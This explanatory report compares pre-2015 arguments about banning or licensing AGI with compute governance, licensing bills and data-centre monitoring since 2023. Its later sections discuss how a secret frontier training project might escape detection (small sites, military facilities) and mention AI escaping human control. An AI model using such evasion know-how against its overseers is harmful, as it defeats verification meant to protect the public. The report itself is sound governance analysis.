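# Pre-2015 Verdicts on Regulating AGI, Compared with Compute Governance and Licensing since 2023

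## What did regulating AGI mean before 2015, and what does it mean now?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Regulating AGI means using laws, treaties or public bodies to decide who, if anyone, may build such a system and on what conditions. From about 2000 a small number of computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers argued over this question while no such system existed. Since 2022 governments have adopted or proposed rules for large AI systems that companies already sell, and for the chips that those systems need. People in both periods discuss bans, licences and treaties, but these measures were usually aimed at research before 2015 and are now more often aimed at a particular model, the company that trains it, or the hardware.

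### What counts as AGI

The main survey of the early period, Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), contrasts AGI with "narrow" AI, which matches people only in particular domains such as chess or arithmetic. An AGI would understand ordinary language well and solve unfamiliar kinds of problems. Sotala and Yampolskiy use this two-way split for simplicity and do not assume that the real boundary is so clean. Other writers used different terms for much the same thing. In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor McGinnis (2010) wrote of "strong AI", meaning machines with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving.

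Rules written since 2023 mostly avoid these terms. They apply to "general-purpose" AI, which can do many tasks, or to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Both categories are easier to meet than AGI, because a general-purpose model doesn't have to reach human level at anything. A model can also beat experts at one task and fail at an easier one, which AI researchers call "jagged" capability. So there may be no single day on which AGI arrives and a law about AGI takes effect.

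### The forms of control

Relinquishment, the most sweeping proposal, means giving up a technology, or the research that leads to it, permanently or indefinitely. Samuel Butler called for war on the machines in the nineteenth century, but the modern argument dates from April 2000, when Wired (2000) published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy treated robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together because the products of all three might copy themselves, so a single accident or malicious act could spread without limit. He rejected leaving Earth and building defensive shields as responses, and instead proposed holding back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which a 1972 treaty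 later extended to other countries. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred what he called fine-grained relinquishment, which would ban some dangerous aspects of a technology while general work on it continued.

A moratorium is a halt that is temporary or lasts until stated conditions are met. Early writers did not always distinguish it from a permanent ban. Weng and colleagues, whose work Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise, considered outlawing AGI either for good or until society had found a way to settle conflicts between human and robot values.

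Under research review, boards examine projects one at a time and leave most work unrestricted. Universities already have institutional review boards for research on human subjects in medicine and the social sciences. Yampolskiy and a co-author proposed similar boards for AI. If a board found that a project was relevant to AGI, it could order supervision, cut the funding, or ban some or all of the work. The boards would also encourage safety research. The American judge Richard Posner wanted a stronger system, with a federal board to review research in dangerous fields and a law forbidding any project that the board considered an undue risk to human survival.

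Under licensing, a developer may not train or release a model until an authority gives permission, much as a drug company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it. Posner's board is similar, except that it would judge research projects, whereas current licensing proposals cover models. One of these proposals is the MONITOR Act, a US Senate bill that would require approval before an advanced model is released (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

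All of these measures can apply only within one country, so many writers also wanted an international agency. Joy discussed a nuclear precedent in Wired. After the Second World War, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer worked on, recommended that states hand their nuclear weapons work to an international body. The Baruch Plan, which grew out of that report, went to the United Nations in June 1946, but the members never adopted it.

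The most detailed scheme for regulating AGI that Sotala and Yampolskiy found was a treaty drafted by a writer named Wilson. A body of experts would decide whether AGI, or another line of research, gave a "reasonable level of concern". If they decided it did, member states would have to regulate the research or even temporarily prohibit it. Wilson also proposed ethical oversight organisations for researchers, monitoring for abuse of dangerous technologies, and some oversight of scientific publications.

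A treaty of this kind needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. Joy thought this would be difficult but possible. He wanted scientists to help by adopting a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and by reporting colleagues who broke the rules.

The usual alternative was differential technological progress. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom (2002) proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For AI, this means getting safety research ahead of capability research. Governments can pursue it with grants alone, as McGinnis wanted. But it is hard to know which technologies to slow and which to speed up. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of better communication networks, which might offer a hostile AGI more machines to break into, or might have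 become more resistant to attack by the time one existed. It is also hard to know when to pursue AGI research. One can argue for waiting until somebody has solved the safety problems, or for starting early, while computers are slow enough that progress would be gradual.

### AGI as a software breakthrough

What a regulator can control depends on what the technology needs. Before 2015, nobody knew what AGI would need. Many people who worried about it expected the necessary hardware to exist already when the decisive software advance came.

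Sotala and Yampolskiy called one version of this the hardware overhang. They compared estimates of the human brain's computing capacity, which ranged from 10^14 operations per second (the roboticist Hans Moravec) to 10^17 (Bostrom), with the supercomputers of November 2012, the fastest of which managed about 10^16 operations per second and the five-hundredth fastest about 10^13. They noted that the two kinds of operation are not strictly comparable, but on these figures the best machines had already reached the range of the brain, although no program could make them think. If hardware kept improving and someone then found the right program, there would be enough cheap computers to run thousands or millions of copies at once. They also described a conceptual breakthrough that would let an AGI run on far less hardware than people had assumed, and an AGI that rewrote its own software to become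 more intelligent, then used that added intelligence to rewrite it again.

Nobody knew which line of research would lead to AGI, either. Programmers might work out the principles of intelligence and write them into a program that needed little computing power and ran on existing machines. They might imitate evolution, which McGinnis raised as a possibility, by making versions of a program compete and advancing the winners to the next round. Or they might copy a human brain into a computer in fine detail, which could take a great deal of computing power. McGinnis thought that there were many routes to strong AI and that researchers would discover more, and he described AI research as something a person could do in a garage. Joy had made a related point about knowledge in general, that anyone can copy an idea for free, without the mining and refining that uranium requires.

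In this view, the computing power that matters is the speed needed to run a mind once somebody has designed it. Hardly any of the early discussion is about the amount of computation needed to produce one, which is what current laws and proposals measure.

### How developers build a frontier model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a public review by more than 100 experts, describes how leading AI models are trained. Most are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. A training program sets the weights, rather than programmers setting them by hand. It feeds examples through the network, measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network has internal representations of patterns in the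 data, which nobody programmed into it.

Developers first gather an immense number of training examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and try to filter out harmful material. During the next stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound and picks up broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, either graphics processing units (GPUs) or tensor processing units (TPUs), which do very large numbers of simple calculations quickly. Some developers own the chips and others rent them. Pre-training produces a "base model", which needs more work before it makes a useful product.

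Developers do that work in post-training. They may train the base model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as medical images. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In one common form, people judge the answers, and their preferences determine the rewards. In another, a computer checks the result, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code works. Bengio and colleagues rate post-training as highly labour-intensive but only moderately demanding in computing power, although they say teaching a model to reason takes more computing power.

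The developer then combines the model with other software. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. The developer deploys the system either to the public or only inside the company, where outsiders see much less of it. Each use of the model is called inference, which also needs chips. "Reasoning" systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they use more computing power per question. Earlier gains had come largely from bigger models and more pre-training, but by early 2026 improvements were coming increasingly from post-training and from this extra computation during use. Assembling the data, staff and computing power to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

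Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per *second*, which is a speed.) Before training begins, developers can estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of data. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The fastest supercomputer of 2012, at 10^16 operations per second, would have needed a little over 300 years to perform that many operations.

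In current policy, a compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Compute governance is the broader idea of regulating AI through the chips and data centres needed to build and run it.

After training, the developer has mainly a very large file of weights. Some companies keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests to it. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Publication helps researchers and firms that could never afford the training, but Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer can't recall the weights, and that users can remove the safeguards more easily and may use the model without anyone monitoring them. Training a frontier model requires an industrial plant, but if the developer then releases the weights, the model spreads about as easily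 as the ideas that worried Joy.

### Timeline

- April 2000: Joy's essay in Wired called for relinquishment of the most dangerous lines of research in robotics, genetics and nanotechnology.
- 2010 to 2014: A small legal and survey literature took shape, from the essay that McGinnis published in April 2010 to Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, which appeared online in December 2014.
- October 2022: The US government introduced the first large export controls on advanced AI chips, forbidding their sale to China without a licence.
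- 2023: President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, governments met at Bletchley in England for the first AI Safety Summit, and Britain and the United States announced safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models.
- 2025: President Trump revoked Biden's order and dropped a planned worldwide system of chip controls, but still barred China from buying the most advanced chips.
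- June 2026: Two members of the House of Representatives, a Republican and a Democrat, released a draft AI law that would override state laws for three years, the subject of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- September 2026: Senate negotiators were working on a bill to let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*; in the House, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the floor, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported.
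- December 2026: Congress had three frontier AI bills before it, SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER, and Hashim and colleagues reported that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

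## What did writers before 2015 conclude, and on which assumptions?

Most writers who considered a general ban on AGI before 2015 thought that it would fail. Some of them wanted governments to leave AI research unregulated and fund a safe version of it, while others wanted regulators with strong powers, including international ones. Writers on both sides often assumed that a small group could develop AGI with little equipment, and much of their reasoning depends on that assumption.

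### The argument for grants instead of rules

McGinnis was responding to fears in American newspapers in 2009 that intelligent machines would escape human control and that computerised weapons would make wars more destructive. He thought both fears were exaggerated. But his case against legal control would apply even if they were sound, because it concerns what a government could enforce. He pointed out that relinquishing AI would require specific legal prohibitions, either in one country or by treaty.

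McGinnis first argued that no state was likely to give up AI alone, because military strength already depended on computing. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was spending billions of dollars on equipment that needed ever more computing power, and American forces went from ten Predator drones in 2001 to 180 at the end of 2007. He also thought the United States shouldn't try, because American power kept a peace that benefited other countries, and an American withdrawal from AI would give "rogue nations" a stronger incentive to develop it.

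The remaining option was a treaty, which he assessed by comparison with nuclear disarmament. Iran and North Korea had shown how hard it is to talk a government out of weapons that bring it strength and prestige, and he judged that international institutions could not verify a ban on making them. He expected a ban on AI to be even harder to verify. Inspectors could look for the few known technologies and the large industrial plant that a nuclear bomb requires, but there were many routes to strong AI, and a person could do the research in a garage. The institutions doing that research at the time were no richer than colleges.

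McGinnis expected many scientists to refuse the oath that Joy had proposed, because they did not share Joy's forecast. He thought governments would stop others from honouring it because national defence needed their work, and private industry would tempt the rest with money. Even a scientist who wanted to comply might fail, because it is hard to tell in advance which discoveries will advance AI. For the same reason, regulators would have trouble knowing which experiments to forbid.

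A purely domestic ban would have the same problem. If research is that easy, a government will struggle to stop its own residents from doing it. They also have more to gain than nuclear researchers do, because AI has profitable uses in many more fields. McGinnis qualified this step, saying it held "at least at current levels of technology", so his conclusion depended partly on how people did AI research in 2010.

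After ruling out prohibition, McGinnis turned to "friendly AI" as his answer to the danger. This was the goal of the Singularity Institute, a small research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He defined friendly AI as a machine with human-like cognitive capacity that will not decide by itself to harm people. He thought this was realistic because evolution favoured animals that put their own welfare first, and a designed machine need not share that history. The machine might still be indifferent to human welfare, but he expected programmers to cure indifference more easily than malice, by making the machine weigh human values in its decisions. Sotala and Yampolskiy were much less confident. They reviewed arguments that human values are too complex to capture precisely in a machine's goals, and that a machine with most of the right values could still produce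 a terrible result.

McGinnis thought the government should encourage friendly AI, but that officials knew too little to write clear requirements for it or to define the finished product that a prize would reward. He therefore proposed grants on the model of the National Institutes of Health, the American agency that funds medical research. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would choose projects that promised to advance AI and include appropriate safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it produced results. If the friendly systems then kept a lead in computing power, they could help people find ways to prevent the dangers of other AI. McGinnis admitted that none of this was guaranteed to work, but he thought it more practicable than relinquishment. According to McGinnis, the Singularity Institute agreed that relinquishment was infeasible but preferred the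 government to stay out altogether.

McGinnis's argument from officials' ignorance to grants has a gap, because the grant panels would need the knowledge officials lack to judge which safeguards are appropriate. He would bring in outside scientists to supply it, but a licensing agency could hire the same scientists. His argument is therefore stronger against a statute with fixed technical requirements than against an expert regulator.

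McGinnis kept to his conclusion after the businessman Elon Musk asked American state governors in 2017 to support regulatory bodies for AI. He replied in Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence* that regulation would slow the United States down and let other countries, above all China, overtake it. He repeated his call for grants and also proposed giving permanent residence, after security vetting, to foreigners with doctorates and to computer science students accepted by American doctoral programmes. He did not repeat his earlier point about garages. He wrote that modern AI is trained on data and worried that China, with its larger population, would generate more of it.

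### Why so few writers wanted relinquishment

Kurzweil had answered Joy several years before McGinnis did, in an essay for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. He accepted that the dangers were real, but asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers had cancelled their treatments because somebody might misuse the same methods. He also doubted that a ban could single out a field such as nanotechnology, which was the end result of a trend towards smaller parts across all of technology and which many separate projects were pursuing for different purposes. He argued that a country that gave up such work would commit "economic suicide", and that the work would continue underground, leaving the least responsible people with all the expertise. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a philosopher's reply to Joy on a website of Kurzweil's writings, adds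 the charge that relinquishment would in practice bring authoritarian control and still fail.

In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007), James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, was closer to Joy. He agreed that the threats from biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI were severe enough to warrant "dramatic action", but opposed moratoria because they "cannot and will not be implemented". He argued that states had never completely prohibited a technology that also had valuable peaceful uses, and that a ban would stop law-abiding countries from working on defences. After the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union and several other signatories secretly expanded their weapons programmes, and research on the same pathogens gave the Americans some capacity to respond. Hughes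 added that new technology might reduce natural catastrophic risks, such as epidemics and asteroid impacts, and that giving up technology could be more dangerous over several decades.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also did not consider relinquishment "a viable class of proposals", mainly because of the historical record. The environmental writer Bill McKibben had collected cases of societies giving something up. China abandoned seafaring in the 1400s, Japan abandoned firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries more recently turned against the pesticide DDT, CFC refrigerants, and genetically modified crops. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that Japan fought in the Second World War, China now has a navy, and American farmers widely grow modified crops. DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, but AGI probably does not have one. The two writers found no precedent for permanently relinquishing a general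 technology with as many uses as AGI, and no theoretical reason to expect it to happen.

These arguments are stronger against a permanent ban than against a temporary halt. Japan eventually returned to firearms, but only after giving them up for a long time, and someone who wants a ten-year pause to finish safety research might be content with that. Sotala and Yampolskiy's claim about precedent covers only technologies given up "for good". Hughes explicitly rejected moratoria, but most of his evidence concerned complete prohibition.

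### What regulation would replace it

Kurzweil's examples of fine-grained relinquishment show how narrow he meant it to be. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had asked researchers not to build physical machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. Another proposal would forbid self-copying machines to carry their own copying instructions and require them to fetch these from a secure central server, which could withhold them. In the same essay in Communications of the ACM, he accepted oversight by regulatory bodies and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. He took some comfort from the fact that computer viruses had done far less damage than people first feared because defences had developed alongside them.

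All of Kurzweil's examples of fine-grained relinquishment come from nanotechnology, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent for AI would be. A rule that keeps instructions on a central server works because a nanomachine isn't intelligent enough to get around it. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Kurzweil thought regulation and partial relinquishment might be insufficient for AGI. He expected AI to become tightly integrated into society, and hoped that improving society's values would lead the machines to reflect them.

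Hughes wanted much more government. He believed people should respond to the new technologies as they had to toxic chemicals and dangerous cars: investigate, educate the public, press for laws and agencies, and keep up the pressure so that industry does not capture the agencies. But he thought these rules had to be global and in place before the threat appeared, because the first disaster might be too large to learn from. He saw voluntary codes of conduct as only a first step. They could buy time, especially if the leading countries also limited exports of technology with military uses, as the United States already did with some encryption software.

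Hughes found the record of arms control discouraging. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, supervised peaceful nuclear power and later investigated states suspected of building bombs. But neither the United States nor Russia accepted inspections "anytime, anywhere" in their treaties of the early 1990s. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and in 2001 the Bush administration abandoned talks on adding them, partly to protect the secrets of biotechnology companies. Hughes concluded that states had made slight progress by supervising the peaceful uses of a technology and none by trying to abolish it. He wanted international agencies with the power to monitor research inside each country, and penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He conceded that this might sound as quixotic as the voluntary abolition he rejected.

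Sotala and Yampolskiy were "generally supportive of regulation" and considered it among the most promising medium-term responses, but they gave many reasons why it might fail. They thought AGI regulation was unlikely in the near future because most academics did not regard AGI as a serious threat. Legislation tends to lag behind technology, and rules for particular uses of AI, such as high-speed share trading, would probably not extend to basic research. Developers who considered the fears overblown might comply only with the letter of the law. Lobbyists would try to influence any bill, some to speed up AGI and others to slow it down. Above all, regulation had to be worldwide, because a single uncooperative country might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and countries had found it very difficult to cooperate on nuclear disarmament and climate change.

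Despite all this, they supported regulation for two reasons. Countries had successfully regulated many technologies by international agreement, and an arms race to build AGI seemed one of the worst possible outcomes. They didn't claim to know which form of regulation would work. Because their support rests on a comparison with the alternative, a reader who thinks regulation is very unlikely to succeed could still accept it, provided that the attempt does no harm. McGinnis would have disputed that it does no harm, because he thought that restraint by the United States would help worse governments.

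### Whether regulators could see the work

McGinnis's claim that researchers could build AGI in a garage with ordinary equipment supports more of the pessimistic case about regulation than any other claim. If it is true, states can't check whether other states are complying, and a government can't police its own citizens. Other writers were less sure of the claim, and some contradicted themselves about it.

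Hughes thought that monitoring would have to be more invasive than nuclear inspection, because the laboratories for dangerous biology and nanotechnology were shrinking. For AI, he considered the idea of a "facility" "completely irrelevant". Surveillance would have to extend throughout the world's computer networks, perhaps by building on the groups that already tracked viruses. One reason is that he suspected a mind might arise spontaneously from the complexity of the internet, as well as being built on purpose, and a spontaneous mind would have no developer to inspect or license. Yet when he defended regulation against the charge that it would kill innovation, he observed that most twentieth-century technological innovation came from large academic, corporate and military laboratories, not from "unregulated" entrepreneurs' garages. He did not apply this observation to the problem of detecting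 AI.

Sotala and Yampolskiy came nearer to doing so. They noted that several authors thought AGI much easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons, but added that cutting-edge research usually needs major investments, which even fairly modest surveillance might detect. If so, regulators would not need to watch everyone. But this remark takes up only half a sentence, and a page later they return to the usual view that AGI needs much less infrastructure than a nuclear weapon and is much harder to detect.

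The fullest discussion came just after the period. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the American lawyer Scherer (2016) described four features of AI development that make it hard to regulate in advance. It is discreet, because it needs little visible infrastructure. It is diffuse, because people in many countries can work on one system. It is discrete, because people can design the parts separately, years apart, without knowing how anyone will combine them. And it is opaque, because a company can keep the inner workings secret. By contrast, nuclear plants and car factories required so much money and equipment that regulators could easily find out who was creating a risk and where.

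Scherer used scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code, to show how scattered AI development could be. By April 2015 its users had made more than 18,000 modifications. On one day that month, nine people from at least four countries made nineteen. Scherer quoted McGinnis's remark that institutions no richer than colleges did AI research. He thought even this overstated the resources required, since anyone with a reasonably modern computer and an internet connection could contribute. He added that larger firms could move their projects abroad if they disliked the rules at home. A treaty might prevent that, but he thought its prospects remote unless countries first built their own regulatory systems or came to agree strongly that AI posed a global catastrophic risk.

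Scherer then argued that although people could develop AI in garages, they would not necessarily develop the most advanced AI there. Google had bought the British company DeepMind for $500 million in January 2014, and the other large technology companies had AI projects too. Money and staff gave them an advantage, and computing power might give them a bigger one. Scherer used an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^18 operations per second. This is about thirty times the speed of the fastest supercomputer of 2015, twenty million times that of the laptop he took as typical, and ten times the highest estimate that Sotala and Yampolskiy had quoted. By this measure, the hardware for AGI did not yet exist, and the machines closest to it belonged mostly to governments, research institutions and large companies. If that continued, he wrote, governments and large corporations might for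 many years be the only ones able to build strong AI, and regulators could readily identify them.

He doubted McGinnis's remedy because this private investment would far exceed any likely programme of public grants. Even if publicly funded researchers worked out how to make AI safe, something would still have to make companies use the results.

Scherer proposed a law that would create an agency to certify AI systems as safe. To get a certificate, a company would test its system and give the agency the results and the complete source code. The agency would then run its own tests, and it could limit the certificate to particular settings. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm the system caused even if they had taken every precaution. A victim could recover the full amount from any company in the chain, from designer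 to seller. With a certified system, the victim would have to prove negligence. Scherer preferred this approach to giving the agency power to ban products, which he thought would stifle innovation.

His scheme also includes early versions of ideas regulators later took up. Companies could test uncertified systems without strict liability if they kept them in a closed environment, and he suggested the rules for these tests might exclude systems above "a certain threshold of computational power". He left the definition of AI to the agency, which would revise it periodically and submit each version to the legislature for approval. Defining AI would be difficult, since the leading textbook of the time gave eight definitions. Any legal definition would probably cover too much or too little, but he regarded this as a familiar problem for lawyers.

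Scherer's liability rules would work only if someone survived to sue and the company could pay. He proposed a compensation fund for cases where the company was bankrupt, at least if the system was certified, but the fund would not help if a catastrophe left no one to sue. He acknowledged that if AI could escape all human control, someone would have to act before it did. But his scheme lets companies sell uncertified systems, so it offers only a financial deterrent against that outcome.

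### The assumptions behind the verdicts

The pessimistic verdicts depended on nine assumptions, and at least one writer disputed each of them.

- AGI needs little infrastructure, so its developers can hide it. McGinnis held this most firmly, and Hughes agreed that inspectors would find no facility to visit. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that large investments might give a project away. Scherer expected the leading developers to be big and visible.

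- Governments can't restrict hardware. Anthony Berglas, who had once wanted to outlaw more powerful processors, came round to this view. The essayist Gwern Branwen disagreed, on the ground that chip production depends on a few expensive factories.

- No law can define what it is meant to control. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-author Joel Pitt argued that nobody had found a clear line between AGI and narrow AI, and Hughes saw none between safe and dangerous research. Scherer thought an agency could write a usable definition and keep revising it.

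- Developers and lobbies will defeat regulation. Sotala and Yampolskiy raised this as a serious risk. Hughes shared the worry about corporate influence but believed that a large enough public movement could overcome it, and Scherer relied on liability to give companies a reason to cooperate.

- Governments lack the knowledge to set requirements. This was the view of McGinnis. Posner and Scherer would have given the decisions to expert bodies.

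- Rival states will not hold back. McGinnis made this the first step of his argument, and the economist James Miller expected most states to cheat on a treaty. The researcher Carl Shulman thought the danger might be great enough to make world leaders cooperate more than usual.

- Nobody can verify compliance. McGinnis called verification of a global treaty "a nonstarter". Joy thought it difficult but possible, Hughes wanted automated surveillance, and Shulman suggested that AI systems could themselves serve as inspectors.

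- No society has permanently given up a general-purpose technology. Sotala and Yampolskiy relied on this when they rejected relinquishment. McKibben and Joy offered historical cases of restraint as evidence that people can choose to stop.

- Alarm will come too late. Goertzel and Pitt thought governments might not act until an "AGI Sputnik", a dramatic achievement that made the prospect obvious, and that treaty talks could then take longer than the remaining work on AGI. Posner was willing to wait and gather information before making a dedicated effort.

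## Can frontier AI be built cheaply and in secret?

Nobody in 2026 could train a frontier model in the kind of garage McGinnis had in mind. Training one takes tens of thousands of chips, and the largest data centers are easy to find in satellite images. It is less clear how long this will help regulators, because developers need less computing power each year to match an older model, and some publish their models' weights.

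### What a frontier model takes

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. The most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost of such a run has grown about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) takes these cost figures from estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry.

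The final training run is only a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this paid for the final training of models it released. The rest went on experiments, basic research and generating training data. In a 2024 study of development costs, Epoch AI attributed 29 to 49% to staff, 47 to 67% to hardware and 2 to 6% to energy.

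A developer can rent the chips, but someone still has to build the data centre. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

Few companies can spend on this scale. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Extending the trend, Epoch expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These counts cover publicly announced models. One company often trains several, so the number of developers at this level is probably well below 30.

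### How outsiders find the sites

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was the largest AI data centre by power in September 2026. By 6 November, Amazon and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it, with about 1,037 megawatts against 946, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, was third with 824 megawatts, slightly more than the city of San Diego uses on average. These figures cover only the computing hardware, and cooling requires additional power.

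Epoch's staff find candidate sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases. They then study satellite images, building permits and company disclosures, and occasionally drone or thermal images. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large site needs a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. Epoch can use the equipment visible in the images to estimate how much power the computers use. When it knows the number and type of chips, it uses a more reliable method, multiplying the number of chips by the power each chip's server draws. Epoch thinks about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. An error of that size could easily change the order of the top three, but all three would still be large.

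Power contracts and chip sales provide other evidence. A company that wants hundreds of megawatts usually has to arrange the supply with a utility, and Barnett suggests that inspectors could use power infrastructure and supply-chain records to check whether anyone has diverted chips to an unmonitored site. Epoch AI estimates total chip sales from financial reports and company disclosures, and subtracting the chips at known sites gives a rough idea of how many are elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Epoch's database covered 86 sites and about 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026, which leaves more than half outside the database.

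Most of this evidence concerns companies that weren't hiding. Epoch's search starts from announcements and news reports, which a secret project would avoid. Such a project could also be too small for Epoch to include, since it generally leaves out sites that will use less than about 100 megawatts when complete. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, draws a little over a kilowatt including its share of the server's power, so the 10,000 chips at the bottom of Barnett's range might need only about 13 megawatts. States may also keep chips in military data centres and refuse to let inspectors in.

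Even at a known site, a satellite image shows little about what the chips are doing. They may be training a new model, running existing models for customers, or both. Outsiders can therefore detect the capacity to train a frontier model much more easily than the training itself.

Barnett suggests that recruitment could also expose a secret programme. Relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, and a government that recruited the best of them might find it hard to stop others from noticing.

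### How quickly training gets cheaper

The argument that people will eventually be able to build frontier AI in a garage starts from the fact that developers need less hardware each year to train a model to a given level. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) attributes this to chips that perform more operations per dollar and algorithms that get more capability out of each operation. Better training data also reduces the compute needed, and many estimates can't separate its effect from that of better algorithms.

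Nobody knows precisely how fast the necessary compute is falling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* uses an estimate that better algorithms cut it threefold a year. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave a best guess of tenfold a year in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho's guess includes post-training and better data.

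MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate. For each level of capability, it identifies the models that successively lowered the compute needed to reach that level, and fits a line to the decline. Ho is wary of this kind of method because each line depends on a handful of models, and some lines have implied absurd rates such as 30,000-fold a year.

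Estimates from small models are much lower. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses a contest in which programmers try to train a small model to a fixed score as fast as possible, and estimates a gain of about 1.6-fold a year. The contest fixes the training data, so this estimate excludes gains from better data. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), compared dollar costs instead. Matching GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, cost about $43,000 at the time and $73 seven years later, a fall of about 2.5-fold a year.

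Suppose a training run costs $100 million today and its cost falls in proportion to the compute it needs. To reach $1 million, the cost has to fall by a factor of 100. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, this takes log 100 ÷ log *r* years. Ho's best guess for *r* is ten, which gives two years, so a run that costs $100 million in December 2026 would cost $1 million in December 2028. The low end of Ho's range gives 6.6 years, and the high end gives 1.2 years.

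| Yearly fall | What the estimate measures | Time from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Compute for small models, with fixed data (*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*) | 9.8 years |
| 2.5-fold | Dollars to match GPT-2 (Karpathy) | 5.0 years |
| 3-fold | Compute, through better algorithms (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements*) | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | Compute, including post-training and data (Ho) | 2.0 years |
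| 60-fold | Compute to catch up with an existing level (MIRI) | 1.1 years |

All of these calculations except Karpathy's hold the price of computing constant. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that this price fell about elevenfold between 2019 and 2024, or 1.6-fold a year. Combined with Ho's tenfold annual reduction, this makes the run about sixteen times cheaper each year and shortens the wait from two years to about 20 months. All the figures assume that somebody already has the data and knows how to do the run.

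The price of *using* a model is separate from the cost of training it. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year, while *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a five- to tenfold fall. These rates resemble Ho's, but they describe what customers pay to use an existing model. Competition between sellers can lower that price without making models cheaper to train.

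Past gains may also be a poor guide to future ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated gains, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind most current language models. They also found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger runs. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

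Developers have already made both changes and can't gain from them again. If later improvements are smaller, today's frontier models could take much longer than two years to become cheap. Ho takes the finding seriously but doesn't regard it as settled. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extends their results to 10^23. Models had also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data is probably the reason.

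### Copying a stronger model

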